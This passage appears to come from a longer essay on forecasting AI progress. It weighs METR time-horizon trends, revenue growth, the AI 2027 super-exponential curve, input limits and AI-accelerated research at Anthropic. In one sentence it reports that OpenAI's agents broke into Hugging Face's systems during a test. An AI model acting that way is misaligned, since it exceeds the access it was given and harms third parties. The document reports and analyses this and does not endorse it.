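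Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published on how often their models succeed at tasks of different lengths given to them by the companies' own staff. He estimates that the horizon at 80% success is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons calculated from index scores are 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

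Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows the project well can be up to ten times as fast. If that explains a full factor of ten, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold, or about two doublings. Even without this adjustment, getting from 16 minutes to 167 hours requires 9.3 doublings, which would take a little over two years at 89 days per doubling or five years at 196 days. A low starting point alone therefore doesn't rule out a near-term date.

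Naam also writes that OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success grew dramatically more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is more damaging to extrapolation than his other finding because, if it continues, the gap will keep widening and a date calculated from test tasks will be wrong by more every year. Four months at one company is a short record, though, and staff choose which tasks to give the models. If they assign harder work as the models improve, the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. Even so, these figures are the most direct evidence about real work, and they count against treating a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do 16 hours of somebody's job.

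Revenue is another measure that doesn't depend on test tasks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Customers evidently find the models more and more useful. However, the growth rate has risen largely because Anthropic, which has grown about tenfold a year, has become a larger share of the total, while OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year. For example, if one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has 10% and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays the same.

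### The super-exponential curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. The forecast behind it gave considerable weight to a super-exponential curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24, and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months.

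One reason given for expecting this shape is that someone who can carry out a one-month project usually needs few new skills for a two-month project, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks requires many. Another is that if an AI system matched people on tasks of every length, its horizon would have no upper limit.

Ord explains an infinite horizon by comparing the horizon to the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe the reliability of machines. A system that fails on average once in 100 hours has about a 99% chance of getting through any one hour, and one that fails once in 200 hours has a 99.5% chance. If a system never fails, the chance is 100% and the time between failures is infinite. An infinite horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The system could still be worse than people at learning from few examples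 or at original work.

So it was reasonable to consider a super-exponential curve, but the date it produced is harder to justify. The physicist who blogs as titotal objected in a 2025 critique that such a curve makes the present level of ability almost irrelevant to the date. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the formula reaches infinity after ten times the length of the first doubling, whether the horizon starts at one second or one week. The 10% was also a judgement rather than a measurement. With a first doubling of four months, the formula reaches infinity in 40 months at 10%, 80 months at 5%, and almost 17 years at 2%.

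METR's data can't yet show whether the doubling time is shrinking steadily or fell just once. The time horizon doubled about eight times between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, the doubling time would have more than halved. The fall from 196 days for the whole period to 89 days since 2024 is about that large, but a single speed-up in 2024 would also produce it.

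### Text, chips and power

Premise 3, that the law will hold until the predicted date, depends partly on the supply of inputs, such as the human-written text that language models learn from. In 2022, researchers at Epoch forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. Two years later they estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032.

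The postponement was short because use grows so fast. If training sets grow 2.5-fold a year, finding ten times as much text delays the shortage by only two and a half years. But developers have also found a partial substitute for text, as papermakers did for rags when those ran short. They have models attempt many math and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, then train them on the successful attempts. Ord warns that progress may level off in fields where answers can't be checked this way. This training may therefore sustain the trend METR measures, which is based on checkable tasks, for longer than it sustains progress in management or law.

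Chips and electricity are harder to replace. In 2024 Epoch estimated that a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030, with power supply and chip manufacturing as the tightest limits. The estimate supports several more years of growth but provides little evidence about the 2030s.

METR looked for shortages inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), it saw no convincing evidence that a lack of computing power, data or new algorithms would become a significant bottleneck within twelve months. METR added that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might have missed something. Of the forecasts for when AI will complete month-long tasks, only the fastest, at ten months, falls within that period.

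### Pauses in 2026

Developers can also slow down before anything runs out. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In September, it announced a broader pause in training and running its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards. That month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

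None of the growth curves described here accounts for such decisions. A two-week pause delays a forecast by only two weeks. A pause would have to last many months and cover several companies to change the trend, and each company has a reason to wait for the others. Anthropic had said that it would slow or pause only if its closest rivals verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. If a company pauses only the release of its best model, the public curve flattens while progress inside the company continues.

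### How far AI speeds up AI research

The case for a transformation (premise 5) relies heavily on feedback, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Companies' own figures suggest this has begun. In one of Anthropic's recurring tests, models try to make training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, the speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code as before, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

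METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside measurement of the overall effect. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3 (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If five points on the index still correspond to one doubling of the horizon, this is acceleration in the strict sense.

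Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary on a little-known news site, says that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

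METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computation used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI. If that guess is right, AI adds about a quarter of the old pace if the pace has risen 1.3-fold, 0.8 times the old pace if it has doubled, and 1.6 times if it has tripled. All three effects are large for a technology that mostly assists researchers, but they are very different starting points for a forecast.

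Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, and in April Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already cast doubt on a claim of fourfold productivity. But the employees' answers could be honest and still be consistent with a doubled pace. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of their work and does nothing for the other half, they get 1.8 times as much work done overall.

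A public test gives more modest results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,500. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models each got up to $10,000 per run to improve on the record from March 2026. Opus 4.8 did best, with a 1.5% improvement, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvement. The test was hard because the volunteers had already found the easy improvements, but research at the leading companies is hard for the same reason.

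Readers can't check METR's main finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the private version of the same document. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

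Even if the pace has exactly doubled, the same past is consistent with very different futures, as in Kendiukhov's model. Suppose a certain amount of progress used to take 24 months and now takes 12. The next gain of that size takes 6 months if the pace doubles again, but 8 if the pace rises only by the same amount as before. Only the first pattern, if it continued, would reach infinity in a finite time. But the two-month difference at the next step is far too small to detect when the present pace could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the old one.

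The type of research that AI speeds up also matters. Ord notes that an AI system can redesign the software around a model in seconds, while a better method for the main stage of training takes months and a successor to today's chip-printing technology takes decades. He expects the fastest kinds of research to run out of improvements soon if the rest stays the same, because they affect only a small part of what makes a model better. METR was told that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

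### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI test scores. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems. The median forecast for June 2022 was 13%, and the actual score was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants forecast when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median forecast was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

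METR's original trend, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, was also too slow. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about four hours in spring 2026, but Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. People close to the research also expected less acceleration than METR reported. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

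*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, at least at first. In early 2026 its authors graded the predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Later assessments depend on what is measured. Naam finds the scenario's task lengths more than 100 times too high when he compares them with real research tasks at OpenAI and Google, although *AI 2027* had defined them on METR's scale and warned that real work might differ. thezvi instead compares the speed-up in AI research and puts events several months ahead of the scenario.
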